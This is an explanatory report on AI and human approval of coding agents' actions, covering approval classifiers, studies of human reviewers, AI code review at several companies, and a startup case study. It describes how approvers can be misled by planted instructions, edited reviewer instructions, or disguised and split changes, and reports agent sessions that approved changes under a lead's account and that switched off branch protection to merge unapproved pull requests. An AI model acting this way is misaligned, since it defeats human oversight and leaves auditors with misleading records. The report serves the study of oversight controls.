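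Auto-review denied about 90% of the overeager test actions and less than 1% of ordinary requests, so it does not simply approve every request. It could miss a larger share of real harmful requests. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and the team warns that it does not protect against an agent that hides its intentions. Such an agent might submit a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

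### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an approver that works with much less information. Claude Code can read files and edit the project without approval. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews most other actions. By default, it blocks pushing code directly to the main branch, deploying to production and changing the agent's own permission settings, unless an exception applies or the user has authorised the action.

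The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands and inputs the agent proposes. Anthropic removes all of the agent's explanations so that the agent can't win approval by writing, for instance, that the user had already agreed. It also removes the results that tools return, because a web page or file could contain planted instructions. Without those results, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

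When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier got worse at handling overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. An approver seems to need the user's instructions more than the agent's account of them.

When one agent assigns work to another, the second agent's classifier treats the instructions as user messages, so a task the first agent invented would look authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the handover and reviews what the second agent did before the results go back to the first.

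The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons about the action before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of harmful actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

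With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. A human approver with the same messages could make this mistake, but could also ask the user what they meant.

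Anthropic later gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is some of the best evidence that a reviewer improves when it has facts that don't come from the proposer. In an Anthropic trial, auto mode also blocked far more dangerous commands than human approvers did.

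Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested three Claude models in auto mode and GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review against 72 attacks that used planted instructions, with ten attempts at each. No attempts succeeded against the Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that gap comes from the agents rather than the approvers. With no approver, the average success rate was 0.09% against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to prevent.

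## Experiments and surveys on people who approve agents' actions

Companies that don't trust a model to approve an agent's work usually ask a person to do it. How well people do this depends a lot on what they are approving. A request to run a command interrupts them during a task, and they have to predict what the command will do. When a change is finished, they can read and test it. A payment usually comes with an invoice or contract that the agent didn't write. Researchers have directly studied how people approve commands and finished code. For payments, the nearest evidence comes from laboratory games in which people share the proceeds of bribery or theft.

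### One dangerous command among many safe ones

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode, in which a classifier reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user, would become the default on most of its subscription plans. Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in March. Anthropic also ran a trial to measure the miss rate, which can't be determined from an approval rate.

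A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed six that the testers stopped.

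| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check behind auto mode. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers would have caught only six of them. If their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. The correlation between the two sets of misses is below 0.1, so the main problem was the testers' overall miss rate of 86%, rather than blind spots they shared with auto mode.

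One explanation is approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention after approving many prompts. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of this drop could come from differences between testers, if those who clicked fastest were also the most likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session.

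The testers had no data or project of their own to lose, so they also had less reason to be careful than most developers. Developers at work might therefore do better, or they might do worse because dangerous commands in real work are often less obvious. The announcement doesn't give either side's false-denial rate in the trial. Anthropic also sells the product that did better.

Data from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different kinds of work.

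### Prompts that nobody reads closely

Many actions never produce a prompt. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. It also found that 62% of users had turned prompts off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. A company that relies on these prompts as its human check should look at its developers' settings first.

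Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as installing software or changing production settings. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

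Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. An agent can delete a database or read a password without leaving any trace in the code it submits, so even a thorough review of the pull request doesn't cover everything the agent did while writing it.

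Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people review more closely either. Among respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely. They may have been watching the agent's output and interrupting when something looked wrong, as 57% of all respondents said they did. But only 20% logged or audited agents' actions, so there was often no record to check later.

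These are people's own accounts of their habits, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible. The more basic problem for separation of duties is that the person who answers the prompts is usually the one who gave the agent its task. Only 21% of respondents said they relied on another developer to review the agent's code, so human approval can mean one person approving work they requested themselves.

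### Approving finished code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

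Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. An approver's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a change is sound.

One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's program ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got towards a test of this kind:

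- In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required automatic checks.
- In 40 cases, they checked a risk specific to the task. In 23 others, the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30 of those 35, they recognised what it meant, and in 26 they fixed the defect.

They fixed only two of the other 36 defects. Most participants made some effort but often tested the wrong thing. An approval record marked "reviewed and tested" would look the same whether or not the test was the right one, so an auditor would learn more from seeing the test itself.

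Skill seemed to matter too. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects, some of which were much harder to find than others, so the overall rate of 39% can't be applied directly to a company's code.

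*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 developers and found that only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Of all respondents, 99.1% said they had accepted code that they later found had a subtle bug. Those who reported reading more carefully reported this less often (a correlation of −0.53), but the developers were rating both their own care and their own mistakes.

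Careful reading also takes time that developers may not have. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who saw weekly commits grow from a few hundred lines to 10,000–20,000 after adopting agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

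*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) reports on 1,788 code reviews by 447 Microsoft engineers. The code author's stated seniority biased the reviews, but disclosing that the author had used AI did not. If an agent submits a change through a technical lead's account, reviewers may therefore judge it partly by the lead's standing, and labelling the change as AI-written might not correct for this.

### Two people and a bribe

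The studies so far concern mistakes and inattention. Separation of duties is also meant to make deliberate wrongdoing harder. Economists have tested the requirement that two people agree, often called the four-eyes rule, in games where participants can profit at other people's expense.

In Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), 192 participants played a bribery game for ten rounds with the same partners. One player, the briber, could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour. The favour gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost outsiders 24. The outsiders were other participants or, in some sessions, the charity Doctors Without Borders.

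In some groups one official decided alone, and in others two decided together. If the two disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. After that, either could block the deal by refusing to agree.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two officials, deals succeeded 47% of the time when each received a full bribe and 42% when they split one. If each official had been as willing as a lone official and had decided independently, about 6% of deals would have succeeded. When the two initially disagreed about doing the favour, the deal still went through in 73% of cases with full bribes and 53% with a shared one. In more than half of the statements in their chats, officials argued for strategies to keep receiving bribes, while they mentioned the harm to others in only about 12%.

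Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, instead put two people on the briber's side. Adding the second person made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, points out that both bribers had to agree to pay and could not talk to each other, whereas Schikora's officials could talk.

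Horten then tested whether talking mattered, using pairs of officials who both had to accept a bribe for it to succeed. Individual officials accepted 52% of bribes with a 30-second chat and 50% without one, but both officials accepted 41% of bribes with the chat and only 25% without it. In the joint-miss formula, the correlation between their decisions rose from about zero to nearly 0.6. Talking made the control much weaker even though it hardly changed each official's willingness to take a bribe. This was a student seminar paper with 177 participants who played for snacks, so it deserves less weight than the other experiments.

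Finance professionals did not behave very differently. Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, let professionals and students take any share of the money belonging to 16 other people. Participants made some decisions alone and others in pairs that had to agree through a text chat. Pairs and individuals took similar amounts.

These games leave out much of what makes separation of duties work in a finance department. Both members of a pair gained from the wrongdoing, and neither was responsible for checking the other. A salaried clerk who approves an agent's payments gains nothing from a false invoice and can report it. The games are closer to two agent sessions that share an aim and exchange messages, although no agents took part. The most useful lesson for human approvers is probably that a proposer who can talk to them may talk them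 out of an objection. Human approvers often read the agent's explanations, which Anthropic hides from its classifier.

None of these experiments measures how well people review payments that an agent has prepared. The 13.6% figure from Anthropic's trial is a poor guide to the performance of a treasurer who checks ten payments a day against their invoices. It may be more relevant to a clerk who approves hundreds of payments a day from the agent's own summaries.

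### Fewer decisions and better evidence

Defenders of human approval can reply that people did badly here because the job was badly designed, and that they would do better with fewer, larger decisions and with evidence that didn't come from the agent. Nobody appears to have tested the whole proposal, but there is some evidence on its parts.

Testers in Anthropic's trial caught a larger share of dangerous commands early in a session than later, which gives some support to asking for approval less often. But even early on they caught only about 17%, so fewer prompts alone would not be enough.

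Some evidence also suggests that people engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A user can reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem, so the higher rate doesn't show that users judged plans more accurately. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who had done so because it was about to run a risky command. Larger decisions can also be harder, and 55% said that large or multi-file changes were difficult to review. Reserving people's attention for changes with serious consequences is probably better than giving them more code to review at once.

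The case for independent evidence is stronger. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 26 of the 35 defects that they had revealed with a test or other evidence. But they chose their own checks, so the more skilled or careful participants may have been better at both finding and fixing defects. A fairer test would give a good independent check to a randomly chosen group of approvers. Wu and colleagues suggest that previewing an action's effects would improve decisions, but they leave this as a hypothesis for others to test.

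Feedback may also help. After participants in the Python experiment saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of this improvement. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Their confidence hardly changed.

Any extra alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. A company could plant harmless test cases among real requests, as Anthropic did in its trial, to measure how much its approvers miss. This might also help keep them alert.

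Vendors are already asking people to make fewer decisions, as OpenAI does with Auto-review. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, but the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

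## Observation of companies and platforms where AI approval replaces a human reviewer

Some companies now accept an AI reviewer's approval in place of a colleague's for part of their code. Reports on this practice cover months of use on real software, which the experiments did not. However, most of the reports come from the companies themselves, some of which sell coding agents, and no company assigned changes to human or AI reviewers at random.

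### GitHub's two rules about Copilot

GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, can both write and review pull requests. By default its reviews are only comments, but since 1 September 2026 administrators have been able to let it approve changes too. These approvals count toward the number a repository requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. Administrators can limit which files Copilot may approve, and new commits cancel its approval just as they cancel a person's.

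A separate rule covers changes that Copilot writes. If Ana asks Copilot to fix the late-fee calculation, Ana's approval of the result does not count. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users that another reviewer must approve it.

The rules that count Copilot's approval and disregard Ana's both follow from the idea that a proposer can't approve their own change. Ana asked for the fix, so GitHub treats Ana as one of the proposers. Copilot's reviewer has a different account from the Copilot agent that wrote the code, so it can pass as a second party.

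The combination could still let a change merge without any human approval. GitHub (2026) announced in August that automatic Copilot reviews now cover pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. If Copilot's approval counts on those pull requests as it does on others, a repository that requires one approval could merge the late-fee fix with only Copilot's approval, even though Copilot's coding agent wrote it. Ana can't supply that approval, although she may know what the fee should be. A company that wants Ben to look at the fix could require two approvals.

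The proposer can also influence the reviewer. According to GitHub, Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. An agent could therefore change fee calculations and, in the same pull request, add a line telling the reviewer to ignore them. Administrators should be able to prevent this by excluding the instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve.

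### Anthropic's review of Claude Code

Anthropic introduced AI review before it removed any human approval. In March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described a system in which several agents look for bugs in a pull request and check each other's findings. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The system did not approve changes at that time, and Anthropic called approval "still a human call".

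These figures suggest that the reviewer raised few false alarms, but they do not measure how many bugs it missed. It was also fairly thorough, averaging about 20 minutes and $15 to $25 per pull request. Copilot usually finishes in under 30 seconds, so evidence about one AI reviewer may not apply to another.

By July, Claude alone was reviewing some changes to the "outer layers" of Claude Code. Two members of the team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that getting there took more than six months. The team removed human review from particular files once the AI reviewer seemed to catch every issue there, while the most critical code kept a human owner who must approve each change. After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to a set of tests for the reviewer. This is a sensible way to prevent repeated misses, but the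 team can judge the reviewer only against issues that someone eventually noticed.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the team's process as of October. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session. Automated tests, a bug review and a separate security review follow, and any open finding blocks the merge. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, though changes to some paths always need a person's approval. After the merge, Anthropic employees use the new version before customers do, and engineers can quickly switch off a faulty feature.

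The team's goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, "who can be the author". If that human is the author, no other person reviews the change before it merges. GitHub's rule would not count approval from someone who had asked Copilot for the same change. Anthropic relies more on compensating controls after the merge. These work better for a broken button than for a leaked password, because switching off a feature doesn't make the password secret again.

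From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert (undo) fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert share had fallen by 40%, total reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Both changes were larger than that, so the total may have risen or fallen. There was also no comparison group, and better models or tests may explain part of the improvement. Doubling the merges also does not double the value. Osmani estimates in *Agentic Code Review* that AI yields about four times as much code but only a tenth more delivered value.

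The revert figures do not cover changes to Anthropic's main shared repository (monorepo), which is separate from Claude Code's. The number of changes in the monorepo rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight. More rounds can improve the code, but they also give a bad change more chances to pass. If a reviewer had an independent 5% chance of missing a fault in each round, and one clean round were enough for approval, the fault would get through within fifty rounds about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Keeping earlier findings open until somebody resolves them avoids much of this problem.

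Anthropic has also relaxed an earlier stage, the security review of planned projects. Teams can approve their own project if Claude rates the launch as low-risk, so Claude's rating determines whether they need a second party.

### Meta's RADAR

Meta has published the most detailed account of AI approval at a large company. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which code changes can skip human review. Meta built it because developers were submitting 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, and AI agents accounted for over 80% of the increase.

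For a change written by an agent, RADAR works in stages:

1. It checks where the change came from. Many come from runbooks, which are prepared prompts for one type of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reverts.
2. It excludes certain code, including any code within the scope of SOX.
3. A machine-learning model scores the risk. Changes from trusted runbooks must be among the safest 50%, and those from other agents among the safest 20%, although one part of Meta largely skips this stage for automated changes.
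4. A language model reads the code. It must place every edit in a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
5. The change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

The comparison is weak evidence on whether RADAR reviews better than people, because Meta sends it the changes least likely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged 90% would contain the other 40% of incident-causing changes, and their incident rate would be 13.5 times lower than that of the flagged group ((0.6 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.4 ÷ 0.9) = 13.5). That difference comes entirely from sorting the changes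 by risk.

The incidents that followed RADAR's reviews are better evidence of what human reviewers would have added. Meta's experts examined these incidents and judged that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them, though they made this judgement in hindsight.

The 60-day record protects well against a runbook that makes frequent mistakes. It would do much less against an agent that pursues its own goal, since the agent could behave well for 60 days and then use its new freedom to pursue that goal. Meta still sends SOX code to a person, so it does not offer RADAR as a replacement for human approval in financial reporting.

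### Smaller companies and the rules for sorting changes

The software company Mirage announced in May 2026 that it no longer required human review on most pull requests. Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* explains how it agreed the policy with its SOC 2 auditors. A script compares the changed files with a list of sensitive paths, such as those for login tokens, database migrations and infrastructure settings. If any file is on the list, a person other than the author must approve the pull request. Otherwise Claude can approve it through a dedicated account, and anything short of a clear approval counts as a request for changes. Every week, a person reviews all the merges Claude approved.

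Mirage's list of sensitive files includes the list itself and the script. An agent therefore can't reclassify the login code as low-risk without a person's approval, which closes one of the main ways an agent could escape the control. But the list classifies edits by file path, regardless of what they do. A lender that copied Mirage's list would treat changes to its late-fee formula as low-risk unless it added the file containing the formula. The weekly review might find an error in the formula, but by then customers could have been paying the wrong fee for several days.

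According to Stark, an AI reviewer at the software company Ona approves low-risk changes, but a person always merges them. Ona treats the merge as the approval event for SOC 2. The head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the criteria or the reviewer's prompt. The merge gives the auditor a name and a time, but whether it adds protection depends on what the person looks at before merging.

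The share of changes that skip human review varies a lot. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a language-model classifier developed with the company's head of compliance. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* puts the share at 19.2%. Its AI reviewer refuses large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review. The payments company Airwallex has kept human review for every change, with "no exceptions, even for code by AI agents", according to an engineering director in Built In's *How These Tech Teams Ship Faster Without Compromising Quality*.

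| Company | What sends a change to a person | What happens after AI approval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Code) | A risk classifier, and paths that always need a person | Employees use it first, then a gradual release |
| Meta | The source of the change, excluded code, a risk score and an AI reviewer | A delay in which a person can reject an agent's change |
| Mirage | A list of sensitive paths | A person reviews it within the week |
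| Ona | Criteria that an AI reviewer applies | A person merges it |
| Intercom | Size, complexity or an engineer's request | The engineer who ships it watches it in production |

### What public repositories show

Companies that publicise AI approval may be unusual. Studies of public code on GitHub cover many more projects, but most of their data come from 2025, before Copilot could approve changes.

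*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 pull requests involving five coding tools. Bot accounts carried out 54 of the merges, or 0.24%. A person had reviewed 33 of those changes before the bot completed the merge, and the other 21 had no recorded review. Some of the 21 may have followed a rule that a person had set up, such as merging automatically once the tests pass. The log records which account merged a change but not who decided to merge it.

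People may not have checked the rest. About three-quarters of the pull requests made with OpenAI's tools went from development to a final outcome with no recorded review stage. Where there was a review, the log doesn't show whether it was a glance or a careful reading. Chung and Hassan also identified agents by account type and name, so they would have counted an agent that merged through a person's login as a person.

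*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of review on 33,596 pull requests written by agents. It found none on 61%, only reviews by agents on 23%, and some visible human involvement on 16%. A maintainer may have read a change without commenting, so the true share with human involvement could be higher. The two studies used the same collection of pull requests, so they don't independently confirm each other.

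Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. Humans were involved in almost the same share of each, 30.1% for agents' and 30.8% for people's. Much of the gap in review may therefore reflect the kind of project that uses agents, rather than a decision to check agents less. However, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as "fix this test", compared with 2% on people's. Someone who directs an agent this way is partly a proposer, even if the platform lists them as a reviewer.

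Whoever proposes a change often merges it too. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that submitters performed 77.5% of merges for agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% for human ones. This is harmless if somebody else approved the change first, but if nobody did, one party controlled the change from proposal to merge.

Projects seem to be becoming more careful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of repositories merging all their agent pull requests without review fell steadily from about May 2025. Among projects that skipped some reviews, agents' changes to tests went unreviewed 69% of the time and their bug fixes 25% of the time. These projects seem to have been informally sorting changes by risk. Treating tests as low-risk is questionable, though, because a faulty test can let later faults through.

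### What a low revert rate can hide

Anthropic and Meta both judge AI approval partly by how often they revert changes. This measures obvious breakage reasonably well, but it has several gaps.

Engineers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault. A late fee that is 40 cents too high might go unnoticed for a year, and a malicious agent would choose faults of this kind. Engineers also repair many faults with a new change instead of a revert, and the Claude Code team uses both methods. Adams and colleagues warn that developers may fix a problem without recording an incident, and that some reverts are only precautions.

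The revert rate also depends on how developers divide their work. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 20, a rate of 2%. If agents split the same work into 2,000 smaller changes with the same 20 faults, the rate falls to 1%, but customers see no improvement. Fast growth in the number of changes can also lower the rate, because a larger share of them are recent and people have had less time to find their faults.

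A revert rate counts a misspelt label and a deleted customer database as one revert each. For the worst failures, a company would rather know the chance that a single merge causes one, and a clean record is weaker evidence of this than it seems. If each merge independently has a probability *p* of causing a serious failure, the chance of none in *n* merges is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence:

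(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

RADAR merged 331,720 changes. A system that merged that many without a serious failure could still have a serious failure rate of about 1 in 110,000. At 30,000 merges a day, that would mean a serious failure about every four days.

At 30,000 merges a day, a failure that occurs once in a million merges would happen about every 33 days on average (1,000,000 ÷ 30,000). At the 2,500 merges a day that Anthropic's monorepo handled in May, it would happen about every 400 days. A company that merges twelve times as many changes therefore needs each change to be one-twelfth as likely to cause a serious failure to keep the number of serious failures the same.

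Demonstrating a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million merges without a failure, or 100 days at 30,000 merges a day. A company that merges 100 changes a day would need 82 years. The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that someone notices every failure. A new model or reviewing prompt could change the rate and make the earlier record less useful. A clean record also provides very little evidence about whether an agent is waiting for a particular opportunity.

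### The argument for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that companies should stop requiring people to review routine changes. The paper makes three claims but offers no new experiment. First, agents can do everything that code review is for, at a lower cost. Second, having agents write code and people review it is a dead end, because people approve whatever looks right and can't keep up with the volume. Third, as AI reviewers improve, people catch too few additional faults to justify the delay.

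The second claim has the most support, including the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people failed to fix most of the hidden defects. But this shows that human review is weak, not that AI review is good enough to replace it. *The End of Code Review?* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a March 2026 benchmark on which AI reviewers together handled only about 40% of real review tasks, though newer models may well do better.

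Crosley, in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, accepts that a group of agents can now replace a person reading code line by line, but argues that the review itself is still necessary. Crosley and Monperrus disagree less than their titles suggest, since Monperrus also wants an independent agent to review each change, and would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

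Monperrus responds to the objection that AI reviewers miss faults by proposing that several independent ones, possibly running on different models, should all have to agree. Kohli's results suggest that this would stop more faults than a vote, though not all of them. Monperrus also proposes reviewers that specialise in security, in response to the objection that a model may overlook the security flaws it tends to write. Monperrus concedes that instructions planted in a pull request could manipulate an AI reviewer, and that nobody has fully solved this problem.

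The larger difficulty is that Monperrus's purposes for code review (finding defects, enforcing style, sharing knowledge and keeping the team informed) leave out the purpose of separation of duties, which is to stop one party from carrying out a harmful change alone. An AI reviewer could do all four tasks better than people and still fail to stop such a change, if it shares the proposer's aim or if the proposer can edit its instructions. Requiring human review for high-risk changes helps only if the system recognises them. An agent trying to avoid that review would have reason to disguise the late-fee change as routine maintenance, or to split it into pieces that each score as low-risk.

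## A case study of a company whose agents approved changes under a person's account

Agents at Bashi AI, a London startup, approved changes through the GitHub account of its technical lead, Manji. Manji's study covers twelve weeks of this work, ending in mid-October 2026. The agents' approvals were recorded under Manji's name, so the company had no count of the changes that merged without a colleague's approval. Mirage can count such changes because its AI reviewer approves pull requests through its own account.

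### The company and its rule

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which would test how it controlled changes to its software. The study covers the lead and two engineers, called E1 and E2. Manji links 657 of the 786 pull requests merged in the twelve weeks to agents, either by an explicit marker or by inference.

On the lead's machine, an orchestrator session planned work and merged pull requests, worker sessions handled individual tasks, and a "PM" session had a model look over changes before approval. All of these agent sessions acted on GitHub through the lead's account.

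The company's rule was that before a pull request could merge into the main branch, someone other than its author had to approve it and a required automated test had to pass. Both had to apply to the exact revision that merged. The team began working under this rule on 28 September, after a setup period without it. The company made exceptions during a transition that followed, and from 3 October GitHub enforced the rule on every merge into main.

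### Checking each merge again

GitHub shows a repository's current protection settings but not its past ones, so nobody can look up whether the rule was on when a particular change merged. Manji instead worked out from the stored records whether each merge had met the rule. For a single pull request, the check works like this:

1. Note which account opened the pull request, when it merged, and which revision merged.
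2. List the approvals, leaving out any from the author's account and any that GitHub has dismissed.
3. Keep only the approvals that came before the merge and name the merged revision.
4. Find the runs of the required test on that revision, and keep only those that passed before the merge.
5. If at least one approval and one test run remain, the merge met the rule.

Gaps in the stored history, such as an old test run that GitHub no longer held, could make a sound merge fail this check but are much less likely to make a bad one pass.

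Manji also had transcripts of the agent sessions, which contain the commands the agents issued. Matching these commands to GitHub's records showed which approvals and merges had come from a session. The table gives the results, leaving out 63 merges of routine updates by a dependency bot.

| Period and destination | Merges | Non-author approval before merge | Approval was for the merged revision | Test passed on the merged revision | Met the whole rule |
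|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, all branches | 391 | 127 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, all branches | 59 | 41 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, main branch | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, other branches | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

During setup, nearly every change passed its test, but about two-thirds merged without anyone else's approval. Once GitHub enforced the rule, all 263 merges into main met it. An auditor who looked only at the records of those merges would conclude that the control had always worked.

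### The 71 approvals

In 192 of the 263 merges, the approval came from an engineer's account. In the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from the lead's account, and the transcripts show that an agent session submitted every one. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried markers showing that an agent on the engineer's side had worked on them. So in about a fifth of all merges into main, one agent worked on the change and another submitted the approval, while GitHub's record listed two people.

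A person may have accepted any number of those 71 changes, from none to all. GitHub's record would be the same whether the lead decided and told a session to pass that on or the session decided by itself. The transcripts also show the command that the session ran and the PM session's review, but not whether the lead had read the code. Manji kept no notes of these decisions and can't reconstruct them now.

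Sessions submitted most of the lead's approvals through a small program that confirmed the test had passed on the exact revision and then approved it. The rule already required that test to pass, so if no person had looked at the change, the approval added only what the PM session's model had noticed.

The 192 approvals from engineers' accounts may not all have been human decisions either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and E1 reported using agents to review code. The 71 approvals are those that the study could show an agent submitted.

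Chung and Hassan found a gap between actor and decision-maker in public merge logs. At Bashi AI, that gap extended to approvals. A bot's account in the public logs at least suggested that a program had acted, but the Bashi AI agents' approvals appeared under a person's account.

By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, where Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to test them. Sampling would not expose the problem, because each one would look like a normal approval by the technical lead. Manji proposes disclosing the approvals to the auditor in the company's description of its systems.

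### Merges with protection switched off

The sessions could also change branch protection, because the lead's account could. On 25 September, three days before the team adopted the rule, one session extended branch protection to administrators. About an hour later, another session removed that restriction. It and its workers then used administrator rights to merge nine pull requests that nobody had approved, and restored the restriction more than two hours later.

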